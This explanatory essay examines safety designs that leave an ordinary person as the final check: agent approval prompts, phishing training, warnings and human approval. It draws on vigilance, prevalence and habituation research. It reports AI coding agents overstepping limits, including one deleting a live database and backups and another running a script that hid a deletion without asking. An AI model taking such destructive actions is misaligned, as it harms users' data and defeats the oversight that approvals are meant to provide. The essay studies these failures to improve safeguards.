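# Safety designs that make an ordinary human the last line of defence

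## What it means to make a person the last line of defence

A last line of defence is the final safeguard before harm, with nothing behind it to catch what it misses. Many safety systems give that position to an ordinary person: an office worker who must recognise a fraudulent email, a viewer who reads a warning before a distressing video, an official who signs off a decision that software has already reached, or a programmer who approves the commands of an AI agent. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps.)

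Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, was in the programmer's position when he lost the database behind his courses. He tells the story in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases according to a "state" file of what already exists. On his new laptop that file was empty, so the agent began to build duplicates of everything. Grigorev stopped it and told it to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the real state file from his old computer, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", which removes everything listed in the state file, instead of deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this sensible and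 agreed. The file now described his live site, so the command deleted the database and its backups.

Grigorev had switched off the agent's built-in requests for permission, so his answer in the chat was the only check left. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). He made this mistake even though he teaches Terraform and had already told the agent not to touch the live site. He recovered the data only because Amazon, his cloud provider, had kept a copy that he did not know about.

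### Four forms of one design

In each of these settings, a system can cause some harm, and its designers put the dangerous case in front of a person and rely on that person to stop it, instead of making the harm impossible. The person is the last line of defence only if no other safeguard would limit the harm when they fail. Clicking a malicious link can do a great deal of damage, but it does little if the computer blocks the malware from installing, so in that case the person who clicks is not the last line.

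A confirmation prompt is a request that a user approve or refuse one action before it happens. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a short description of the action, such as "Run the test suite", above the exact command. The user can answer yes, yes with no further questions about commands of that kind, or no. Some prompts also offer a switch to an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews the actions in the user's place. Commands that only read files mostly run without a prompt. The second kind of yes and the automatic mode both reduce the number of later prompts, and users have a reason to choose them because many such requests cause approval fatigue, a loss of attention.

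Phishing training prepares employees for scam messages meant to install malicious software, obtain a password or trigger a payment. Employers send simulated phishing emails, and employees who click get an immediate lesson, known in the industry as embedded training. Dezhi Yin, a researcher whose work is featured in the University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing*, says employees are "widely considered the last line of defense" in that industry. The slogan "human firewall" expresses the same idea.

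Content warnings describe what a film, post or page contains and leave the viewer to decide whether to continue. Commercial chatbots similarly carry a standing notice that the system can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite this notice as an example of oversight that falls to users. Such notices don't remove any harmful or mistaken content, so the protection depends entirely on what people do after reading them.

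In human-in-the-loop approval, an automated decision takes effect only after a person accepts it. For example, software might score a benefit claim, and a caseworker would then confirm or reverse the result. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the term "human in the loop" also covers people who give feedback or label data. One risk of approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

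Phishing differs from the other three forms in that the employee gets no signal that a decision is due. People can tell they have a decision to make when they see a prompt, a label or a case file, but a phishing email looks like ordinary work, so the employee has to think to question it.

### The chain from notice to action

For any of these checks to work, the person must notice the danger or the message about it, understand it, judge the case correctly, and be willing and able to act. These steps are condensed from a checklist for designers by Lorrie Cranor, a computer security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Her 2008 paper, *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, builds on a model from the science of warnings. In her framework, a person receives a communication, processes it in several stages and, if all goes well, responds with the right behaviour. Distractions,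 technical faults or an attacker can block the communication on the way.

| Step | Parts of Cranor's framework | Some causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Attention switch, attention maintenance | Competing alerts, the user's main task, small type, habituation (a weakening response to a repeated stimulus) |
| Understand | Comprehension, knowledge acquisition | Jargon, unfamiliar symbols, no instruction on what to do |
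| Judge | Knowledge retention and transfer, personal knowledge and experience | Training examples unlike the real case, a wrong picture of the situation |
| Be willing and able to act | Attitudes, motivation, capabilities, behaviour | Conflicting goals, earlier false warnings, missing skills or controls |

Cranor deliberately left the relations between the parts of her framework loose and warned against reading them as a strict sequence. The framework also has no separate stage for judgement, which makes sense for many of the warnings she had in mind, where software had already identified the hazard and the user only had to heed the warning. A person who approves commands or decisions must also assess whether there is a hazard, so judgement needs its own stage.

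People can miss a warning for trivial reasons. One of Internet Explorer's phishing warnings usually appeared a few seconds after the page loaded, and it vanished as soon as the user typed anything. Cranor noted that someone already filling in a web form could dismiss it without seeing it.

AI agents' approval prompts are particularly hard to understand because they generally show a command and leave the user to work out its effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file, but had to approve a chained script that tested whether the file existed, printed an error if it did not, made the substitution and then searched the result. A short command can be just as hard to understand. In another case they collected, an agent tried to delete a file whose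 name was a single tilde. Command-line programs read an unquoted tilde as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead.

The wording of the question can also mislead. When opening a new folder, Claude Code used to ask whether the user trusted the files in it. It did not make clear that answering yes let it execute those files without asking again. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) lists this as a security vulnerability, and Anthropic fixed it by rewriting the warning.

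Grigorev's case belongs under judgement. He saw the proposal and knew exactly what the command did, but he was wrong about which state file was in the folder. In an older example from Cranor, a user decides that an attachment is safe because it comes from a friend, but the friend's computer has a worm that emails itself to everyone in the address book. Paying more attention to the message would not have helped either of them much, because each needed a fact that the message did not contain.

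Finally, the person must be willing and able to act. Security messages usually interrupt some other task, and a user who minds the delay more than the risk will tend to ignore them. Inside an organisation, rank or fear may keep a reviewer from reversing an error they have spotted. A summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) of the European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists among the conditions for effective oversight that operators can override the system and can do so "without fear of repercussions".

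### Catch rate, false alarms and base rate

The catch rate of a check is the share of dangerous cases that it stops; the rest are misses. Because a catch requires every step in the chain to succeed, the catch rate is the product of the success rates of the steps, each counted among the cases that got through the step before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person notices 90% of dangerous cases, understands 90% of those, judges 90% of those correctly, and acts on 90% of the correct judgements:

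0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If a check has four steps and each works 90% of the time, it catches about 66% of dangers. Perfecting one step, say by making the warning impossible to overlook, raises that only to 73%. Catching 90% would require each step to work about 97.4% of the time. Where a single miss is enough for disaster, every danger must be caught, and the chance of that is under 2% for ten independent cases at 66% each.

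The product doesn't count cases where a person prevents harm by luck. A person may refuse a dangerous action because they are confused, or leave a blocked web page because they mistake the warning for a temporary fault. Designers can make these cases more common by keeping the action blocked until the person overrides the block.

Catch rate alone is not enough to judge a check, because a reviewer who refuses every request catches every dangerous one. False alarms, which are warnings about or refusals of something harmless, also matter. How much they matter depends on the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous. If 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous, the base rate is 0.1%. A reviewer with a catch rate of 66% stops 66 of the dangerous requests. If that reviewer also refuses 2% of the harmless requests, that adds 1,998 false alarms, and only about one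 refusal in 31 is justified. Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when danger is rare, because a reviewer who approved all of these requests without looking would be right 99.9% of the time and stop none of the dangerous ones.

### Why designers choose a person

The most obvious reason to rely on a person is cost. A dialogue box or a training course is cheap to add to an existing system, whereas rebuilding the system so that the danger cannot arise may be slow and expensive. Phishing simulations are also popular partly because of the clear metrics they allegedly provide, according to *Phishing attacks*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance warns that employers who value an absence of reported problems encourage staff to keep quiet.

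A better reason to rely on a person is that sometimes only they know what matters. Software cannot easily tell whether an attachment is odd coming from a particular colleague in a particular week, or whether a folder holds scratch files or the only copy of someone's notes. Another is respect for people's choices. A viewer may want to watch a distressing video, and browser makers in 2008 believed they had to let users proceed to suspected phishing sites. Cranor accepted that a fully automatic system can be too restrictive or inconvenient, and that policies have special cases that are hard to program.

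Legal compliance is another motive for human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues count it among the main ones, alongside preventing harm and putting ethical priorities into practice, and cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires oversight for some systems. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles that a human may fill. Correcting errors is one, and others concern dignity, accountability, friction, or simply the presence of what the paper calls a "warm body". An organisation can therefore have a sound reason to put a person in the loop even if that person catches very few errors, but it makes a mistake if it then treats their presence as evidence of safety.

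The last and least comfortable motive is that the person takes over whatever risk the engineers have not removed. In July 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning* that the agent had wiped a folder of personal notes while packaging some software. By the user's account, the agent did not ask for confirmation. The command it ran named only a packaging script, which contained the deletion. "I would have refused if I had known," the user wrote. A reply on the company's forum conceded that Cursor's deletion checks do not inspect the logic inside scripts, and advised users to treat scripts from the agent as untrusted and review them before running them. That advice may be prudent, but it gives users the task that the product's own checks could not do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents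 is now left almost entirely to users, who mostly lack the means to do it.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers have long ranked the ways of controlling a hazard. The *Hierarchy of Controls* that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health publishes for workplaces lists five, from most to least preferred: eliminating the hazard, for example by no longer using a toxic chemical; substituting something safer; engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation; administrative controls, which include training; and protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators. The first three rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction", while the last two require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Engineering controls can cost more at the start but tend to cost less to run. Warnings belong near the bottom with training because they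 too protect only through what people do, and Cranor reports that specialists in warnings regard them as a last resort.

The ranking reflects general effectiveness, and NIOSH still sees a use for the lower levels while better controls are being prepared or where none will work. Grigorev's repairs show how the levels combine. He turned on deletion protection for the database and a Terraform setting that prevents its destruction. Both are engineering controls that still work if he mistakenly approves a deletion. He also moved the new website into a separate Terraform project. A nightly job now copies the backups to storage that does not depend on the database, which does not prevent a deletion but lets him recover the data afterwards. He did not go as far as elimination, which would have meant giving the agent no access to the live system. He judged full separation too much overhead for a one-person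 project, though he recommends it for anything serious.

The same logic applies to email. The NCSC advises four layers of defence: keep malicious messages from reaching users, help users spot and report them, limit the damage from those that get through, and respond quickly to incidents. NCSC's *Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024) describes a campaign against a financial company of about 4,000 staff. The attackers sent 1,800 malicious emails, of which 50 reached inboxes. Staff clicked on 14 of those, and malware installed itself once. Staff therefore caught at most 72% of the emails that reached them, since some of the 36 they didn't click may have gone unread. That rate was tolerable at this company, but if all 1,800 emails had reached staff and drawn clicks at the same rate, there would have been about 500 clicks, each of which could have caused an infection if the computers had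 no protection.

Cranor recommended a similar order of preference to designers. They should list the points where security depends on a person, automate what they can, look for likely failures in the remaining tasks, and support people in doing them, then repeat the process. An automatic tool that seemed too error-prone on the first pass may be worth reconsidering once designers learn that people do the job even less reliably. Early anti-virus programs asked the user what to do about every virus they found, but by 2008 many repaired or quarantined the file by default.

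## Watching for rare dangers

The worked example above gave every step in the chain a fixed success rate of 90%, but real success rates vary with working conditions. Psychologists have studied two conditions that lower them. People watching for occasional signals detect fewer of them the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement), and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Either effect can occur alone. A reviewer who has just sat down can miss a rare danger, and someone an hour into a watch can miss signals that arrive every two minutes.

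The tasks behind the two findings also differ. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals. A watcher whose attention drifts has no second chance to see one, but an X-ray image stays on the screen until the person reading it moves on.

### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission to find out why British Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes the laboratory task he designed. A thin line like a clock hand moved around a plain white background, imitating a radar sweep, and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched for two hours and had to report each one. Their detection rate dropped steeply during the first half hour and more slowly after that.

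Other laboratories found similar curves. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three of them from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to a little above 50% in the other two.

Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. A half-hour break reduced or removed it, and so did an interruption as small as a telephone call. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Mackworth found that telling observers how well they were doing helped too, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Designers therefore have little reason to expect much from a line of text that tells users to check carefully.

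### Sensitivity and the criterion

A detection rate can fall because people have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or because they have become more reluctant to report a signal. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these causes.

Suppose each request gives a reviewer an impression of danger whose strength can be expressed as a single number. The impressions from harmless requests form a bell-shaped curve around a low average, and those from dangerous requests form a curve of the same width around a higher average. The curves overlap, because some harmless requests look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer refuses any request whose impression is stronger than a cut-off called the decision criterion. Psychologists call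 a high criterion "conservative", which can confuse newcomers, because a conservative reviewer in this sense rarely raises the alarm.

With d′ = 2 and a criterion halfway between the averages, the reviewer catches 84% of dangerous requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones. Raising the criterion by one standard deviation cuts false alarms to about 2% but also cuts the catch rate to 50%, even though the reviewer can tell the two kinds of request apart as well as before. If d′ rises to 3 and the criterion is back at the halfway point, the reviewer catches 93% of dangerous requests and refuses 7% of harmless ones.

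The idea was unfamiliar at first. At a symposium on vigilance in 1961, a participant reported that practice had helped observers make more correct detections and fewer false ones, and supposed that their criteria had become stricter. "No, that is not so," replied the British psychologist Donald Broadbent, who then explained the theory on a blackboard. A stricter criterion would have reduced both correct and false detections, so the observers must have become more sensitive.

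### What changes during a watch

Broadbent suspected that the vigilance decrement, the decline in detections during a watch, was a change in observers' criterion for reporting a signal. In 1963 he and Margaret Gregory published experiments that supported him, although detections did not decline in them. The same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that d′, a measure of how well observers can tell signals from noise, fell during a watch. Researchers have argued about the cause of the decrement ever since.

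By 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, had reviewed dozens of studies and found that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion as time passed. Their sensitivity usually held steady, and where it fell significantly, the loss was about 20%. In the studies that Raja Parasuraman then classified, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in a larger analysis in 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in a wide variety of tasks.

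Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these losses might be artefacts. Modern vigilance tasks are often so easy that observers raise hardly any false alarms. If observers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target, detections fall but false alarms can barely fall further, so the calculated d′ falls even if sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers asked participants to spot words for four-legged animals and gave one group lures, which were the names of other creatures. Sensitivity seemed to decline when all responses were included. When the researchers compared only targets and lures, the decline disappeared, but the shift to a stricter criterion remained.

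The watcher may also stop attending for a while, a possibility two researchers raised as early as 1963. A daydreaming watcher reports neither real signals nor false alarms, so in the data these lapses look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a method that can separate lapses from changes in criterion and sensitivity, and found evidence for all three. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, later studies with the same method found only the criterion shift and the lapses to be robust.

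Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but that rejecting such losses in every situation goes too far. The criterion shift, in which people become less willing to report a danger, has the firmest support. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A break may help someone whose attention has lapsed, while someone with a strict criterion needs a reason to expect more danger or to fear it more.

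One explanation of the shift links it to the prevalence effect. After analysing 30 published studies, A. Craig argued in 1978 that watchers at first expect too many signals, then lower their reporting rate towards the true rate of signals. If so, part of the vigilance decrement is people learning how rare the signals are.

### Missing what is rare

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often targets appeared in displays that somewhat resembled airport baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% of the displays did.

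*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) has since combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence of 1–30% and one of about 50%. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one (a more conservative criterion). The standardised difference was 1.8, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis.

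According to a leading account of the effect, when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up the search sooner. Eye-tracking supports the second part of this account. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Rarity damages both noticing and judging in the chain described earlier.

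Expertise does not remove the problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

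The researchers acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, but they argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The false-alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), though the difference was not statistically significant. These figures imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a stricter criterion may not explain the whole gap between the settings. Some of the difference in d′ could come from treating 14 radiologists with different criteria as one observer.

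Airport screeners show the same pattern. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had 125 recruits search simulated bags in five blocks at the end of their training. In the fourth block, half the bags held a threat, and recruits learned after each bag whether they had been right. In the other blocks, at most 5% of bags held a threat, and recruits got no feedback. Recruits found a larger share of the threats in the fourth block. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, and proposals to plant test cases in real work draw on this result.

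Few experiments test targets that appear less than 1% of the time, because participants would have to sit through thousands of harmless cases to see a handful of targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search X-rayed bags for illegal items. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the study's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, the data covered about 200 million trials and 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less at stake than real screeners, and the rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may come from how recognisable each one was. Still, the gap is very large,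 and many real dangers have base rates in this range.

### Why a careful reviewer also misses rare dangers

Even a perfectly rational reviewer would raise the criterion for reporting danger as danger became rarer, so these misses aren't necessarily due to carelessness. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much the criterion should rise.

Let p be the base rate of dangerous requests. A reviewer who wants to keep the total expected cost as low as possible should refuse a request when approving it has the higher expected cost. That happens when the impression it leaves is more than β times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a harmless one, where

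β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss)

With two bell curves of equal width, this rule puts the criterion at d′/2 + ln β/d′ standard deviations above the harmless average (ln is the natural logarithm). The catch rate is then

Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose d′ is 2, refusing a harmless request wastes one minute, and approving a dangerous one creates 600 minutes of repair work. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, β is 999/600, or about 1.67, and its logarithm is about 0.51. The catch rate is then Φ(1 − 0.255), or about 77%. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, β is about 167 and its logarithm is about 5.12, so the catch rate is Φ(1 − 2.56), or about 6%.

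| Base rate | Best β | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.165 | 97% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.67 | 77% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16.7 | 34% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 167 | 6% | 0.02% |

The reviewer in the bottom row is as skilled and attentive as the one in the top row. If this reviewer tried to be more careful by using the criterion from the second row, then over 100,000 requests they would waste about 174 more hours on needless refusals and save, on average, about seven hours of repair. Being more careful would be a mistake by the reviewer's own standards. For a 77% catch rate to be worthwhile at this base rate, a miss would have to take 1,000 hours to repair instead of ten, or d′ would have to double to about 4.

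The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the base rate and both costs, examines every request with full attention, and loses nothing by refusing a dangerous one. The last row also depends heavily on the shape of the bell curves far from their averages. If some dangerous requests carry an unmistakable sign, a reviewer will catch those however rare they are. But lapses of attention would lower the real catch rates.

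People may also give the consequences of errors less weight than the formula requires. In the formula, making a danger ten times rarer but ten times more harmful to miss leaves the criterion almost unchanged. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, different targets earned different rewards. Higher rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. A reviewer's criterion also depends on the consequences the reviewer feels. If a caseworker is held responsible for delays while a claimant bears the wrong decisions, the criterion that suits the caseworker will be stricter than the one that suits everyone together.

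### From search displays to prompts and emails

A confirmation prompt stays on screen until the user answers it, and an email stays in the inbox, so checking them is more like reading a mammogram than watching Mackworth's clock. The prevalence effect is therefore more relevant to most of the checks described here than the vigilance decrement, which matters mainly when someone approves requests for hours.

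People are also more likely to miss a hazard in a brief scene when hazards are rare. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), people watched short road videos, and their miss rate was more than twice as high when 4% of the videos contained a hazard as when half did.

The main reason to doubt that laboratory figures carry over is that many experiments tell participants after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments with this feedback than in those without it. They suggest that a long run of "correct, nothing there" teaches people how rare targets are. Mackworth found that feedback restored detection, but his observers had a different problem, which was that their detection declined over a long watch. Two studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss, one on road hazards and one on matching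 unfamiliar faces, found a prevalence effect only when participants received feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the reverse and widen a category to include more cases as its members become rare.

Most people who approve commands or open emails aren't told whether each decision was right, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them. But they do see that nothing bad happened after their last hundred approvals, which may affect them in much the same way. The wording of the task also matters. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that the effect shrank dramatically when participants had to pick out the item most like a target in every display, instead of saying whether a target was there. An approve-or-refuse prompt resembles the usual present-or-absent question, which produces the effect.

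In other respects the laboratory task is easier than the real one. Participants know that they are searching and roughly what a target looks like, whereas a phishing email looks like ordinary work. A dangerous command has no standard appearance either. Grigorev's was dangerous only because of which state file was in the folder. These differences lower d′. In the example above, halving d′ to 1 cuts the best reviewer's catch rate from 77% to about 50% when one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and to almost nothing when one in 100,000 is. Prompts also look nearly the same each time, so habituation can weaken the reviewer's response before any of these calculations apply.

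## Repeated warnings and the habit of dismissing them

A warning that looks the same every time can lose its effect through habituation, even on a rested person who would recognise the danger if they read it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes how this happens. People form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. The next time, the brain compares the warning with that model, automatically and without the person's awareness. If the two match, the brain suppresses its response, and the person relies on memory instead of looking again. Each repetition makes the model more stable. Some of the response returns after time away from the warning, because the memory fades, and a warning that no longer fits the model also attracts attention again.

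Tiredness can look like habituation, but a tired person responds less to everything, while a habituated person still responds to something new. People may also ignore a warning deliberately because it is usually wrong, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. More accurate warnings would change their minds, but a new colour would not. The common term "warning fatigue" means reduced attention to warnings after many of them, whichever of these is the cause.

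### Habituation over days and weeks

Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people once a day for five days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the warnings among them were. Forty warnings appeared four times a day. Twenty of these kept the same form, and the other 20 had a different variation each time: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The other images showed ordinary software, and 20 of them were new each day, which let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

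Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings repeated within a session, and activity in the insula fell from day to day. Participants' eyes stopped at fewer points on each warning, 9.1 on average on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline, and the scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Attention to warnings that changed appearance fell more slowly, but it did not recover better overnight, as the researchers had expected it would.

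Few people see 160 warnings a day, and the scans could not show whether anyone would obey one. The second experiment therefore followed 102 students on their own Android phones for three weeks. Every weekday the students installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. A warning before each download listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told students to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Every student had passed a quiz on this list and risked losing course credit for reviewing too many such apps.

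At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, and those whose warnings changed appearance refused 76%. On average, they saw fewer than five warnings a day. In the study's statistical model, each further warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

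The rarity of danger cannot explain this decline, because more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The changing designs were not simply more alarming either, since both groups began at 87%. The crying-wolf effect is harder to exclude, because nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups. That is a good answer for the 21-point gap between the groups, but the 11 points that the second group lost could reflect habituation or the crying-wolf effect. Three weeks is also too short to show whether people eventually get used to changing designs.

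The students' warnings kept the same frame while their contents changed, much like an AI agent's approval prompts. Vance and colleagues summarise an earlier online experiment in which participants saw a rapid series of identical dialog boxes before the text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

### What browser users did

Until 2013, most research on browser warnings suggested that people ignored them. In one laboratory study, between 55% and 100% of participants continued past a warning, depending on the browser and the website. But when other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

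Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied real browsing instead, using data on more than 25 million warnings, shared by Firefox and Chrome users. Some warnings concerned websites on a list of known malware and phishing sites. Others appeared when the browser could not confirm from a site's digital certificate that the connection was private and led to the real site. An attacker can cause this, but so can a badly configured website, and the browser usually cannot tell which. The table shows the share of warnings that users continued past.

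| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection security | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six kinds of warning, users heeded the warning more often than not. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct. Connection warnings were less reliable, and earlier researchers had found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered one because they were misconfigured.

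The 37-point gap between the two browsers' connection warnings exaggerates the difference in users' behaviour. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. If someone left one faulty site at the warning and visited a second one nine times, Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through (50%), and Chrome ten warnings and nine click-throughs (90%). Chrome also did not let users bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points.

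Chrome users also showed signs of warning fatigue. The most common certificate error, an untrusted issuer, caused 56% of the browser's connection warnings. Users continued past 81.8% of these but only 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates, and they clicked through the untrusted-issuer warnings faster. However, the most common error may also have been the most often harmless, and the data did not show which warnings were false alarms.

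### A design that favours the safe choice

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google then redesigned Chrome's connection warning. The researchers wanted people to understand the new warning or, failing that, to act safely. They gave the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", an approach they call opinionated design.

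In an experiment on pre-release versions of Chrome, users heeded 30.9% of the old warnings. New wording in the old layout made little difference (32.1%), but the same wording in a new layout raised the figure to 58.3%. When Google released the new warning to all users in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. About four months later it was still 61%, so novelty alone cannot explain the gain.

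The new wording did not achieve its main aim. A survey asked people whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or give the computer malware. Only 49% of those who saw the new text chose the first answer, which was correct, and this is no better than guessing. The layout made people act more safely without helping them understand the danger. Felt and colleagues could not tell real attacks from false alarms, so the redesign probably also turned more people away from harmless sites. In signal detection terms, it may have made users more willing to turn back without making them better at recognising danger.

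Habituation may also matter less for browser warnings than for the students' app permissions. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. Users' reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning varied with the context, and the researchers found no single dominant failure such as habituation. A survey is a weak test of habituation, because people may not know that they have stopped looking. But the result fits how often people saw the warnings. According to Felt and colleagues, most Chrome users saw at most one connection warning a month, while the students saw several permission warnings a day.

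### Browser warnings in 2025 and 2026

Chrome now limits how often a warning appears. In October 2026 it began asking all users by default before opening a public website over plain HTTP, an unencrypted connection that an attacker on the network can read or alter. Previously it only labelled such pages "Not Secure". DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that users can overlook this label, and even those who notice it see it only after the connection has exposed their data.

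Warning before every HTTP page would interrupt about one in 50 page visits, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). To interrupt people less often, Chrome warns only about sites the user has never visited or has not visited recently, and it skips local addresses such as those of home routers. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a site must go unvisited for at least two weeks before Chrome warns about it again. In Google's early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no such warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. These figures measure how often Chrome interrupts people, not how many turn back when warned.

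Chrome users could see more connection warnings from 15 March 2027. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the browser will then show a full-page warning for sites whose certificates depend on a type of cryptographic key that it will no longer trust. Google has contacted the certificate issuers concerned, and site owners can replace their certificates before the deadline. Visitors to sites that miss it will see a warning that most of them cannot distinguish from a sign of an attack.

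### Drug alerts in hospitals

Doctors see far more warnings than most browser users. When they prescribe a drug, software may alert them to an allergy, an unsuitable dose or an interaction with another drug, and they can usually override the alert. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study of several healthcare systems in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%.

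A high override rate does not by itself prove fatigue. The same review describes a medical centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden that 92% and acted on the other four or so, while a doctor who overrode 92% out of habit would have missed most of those four. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily.

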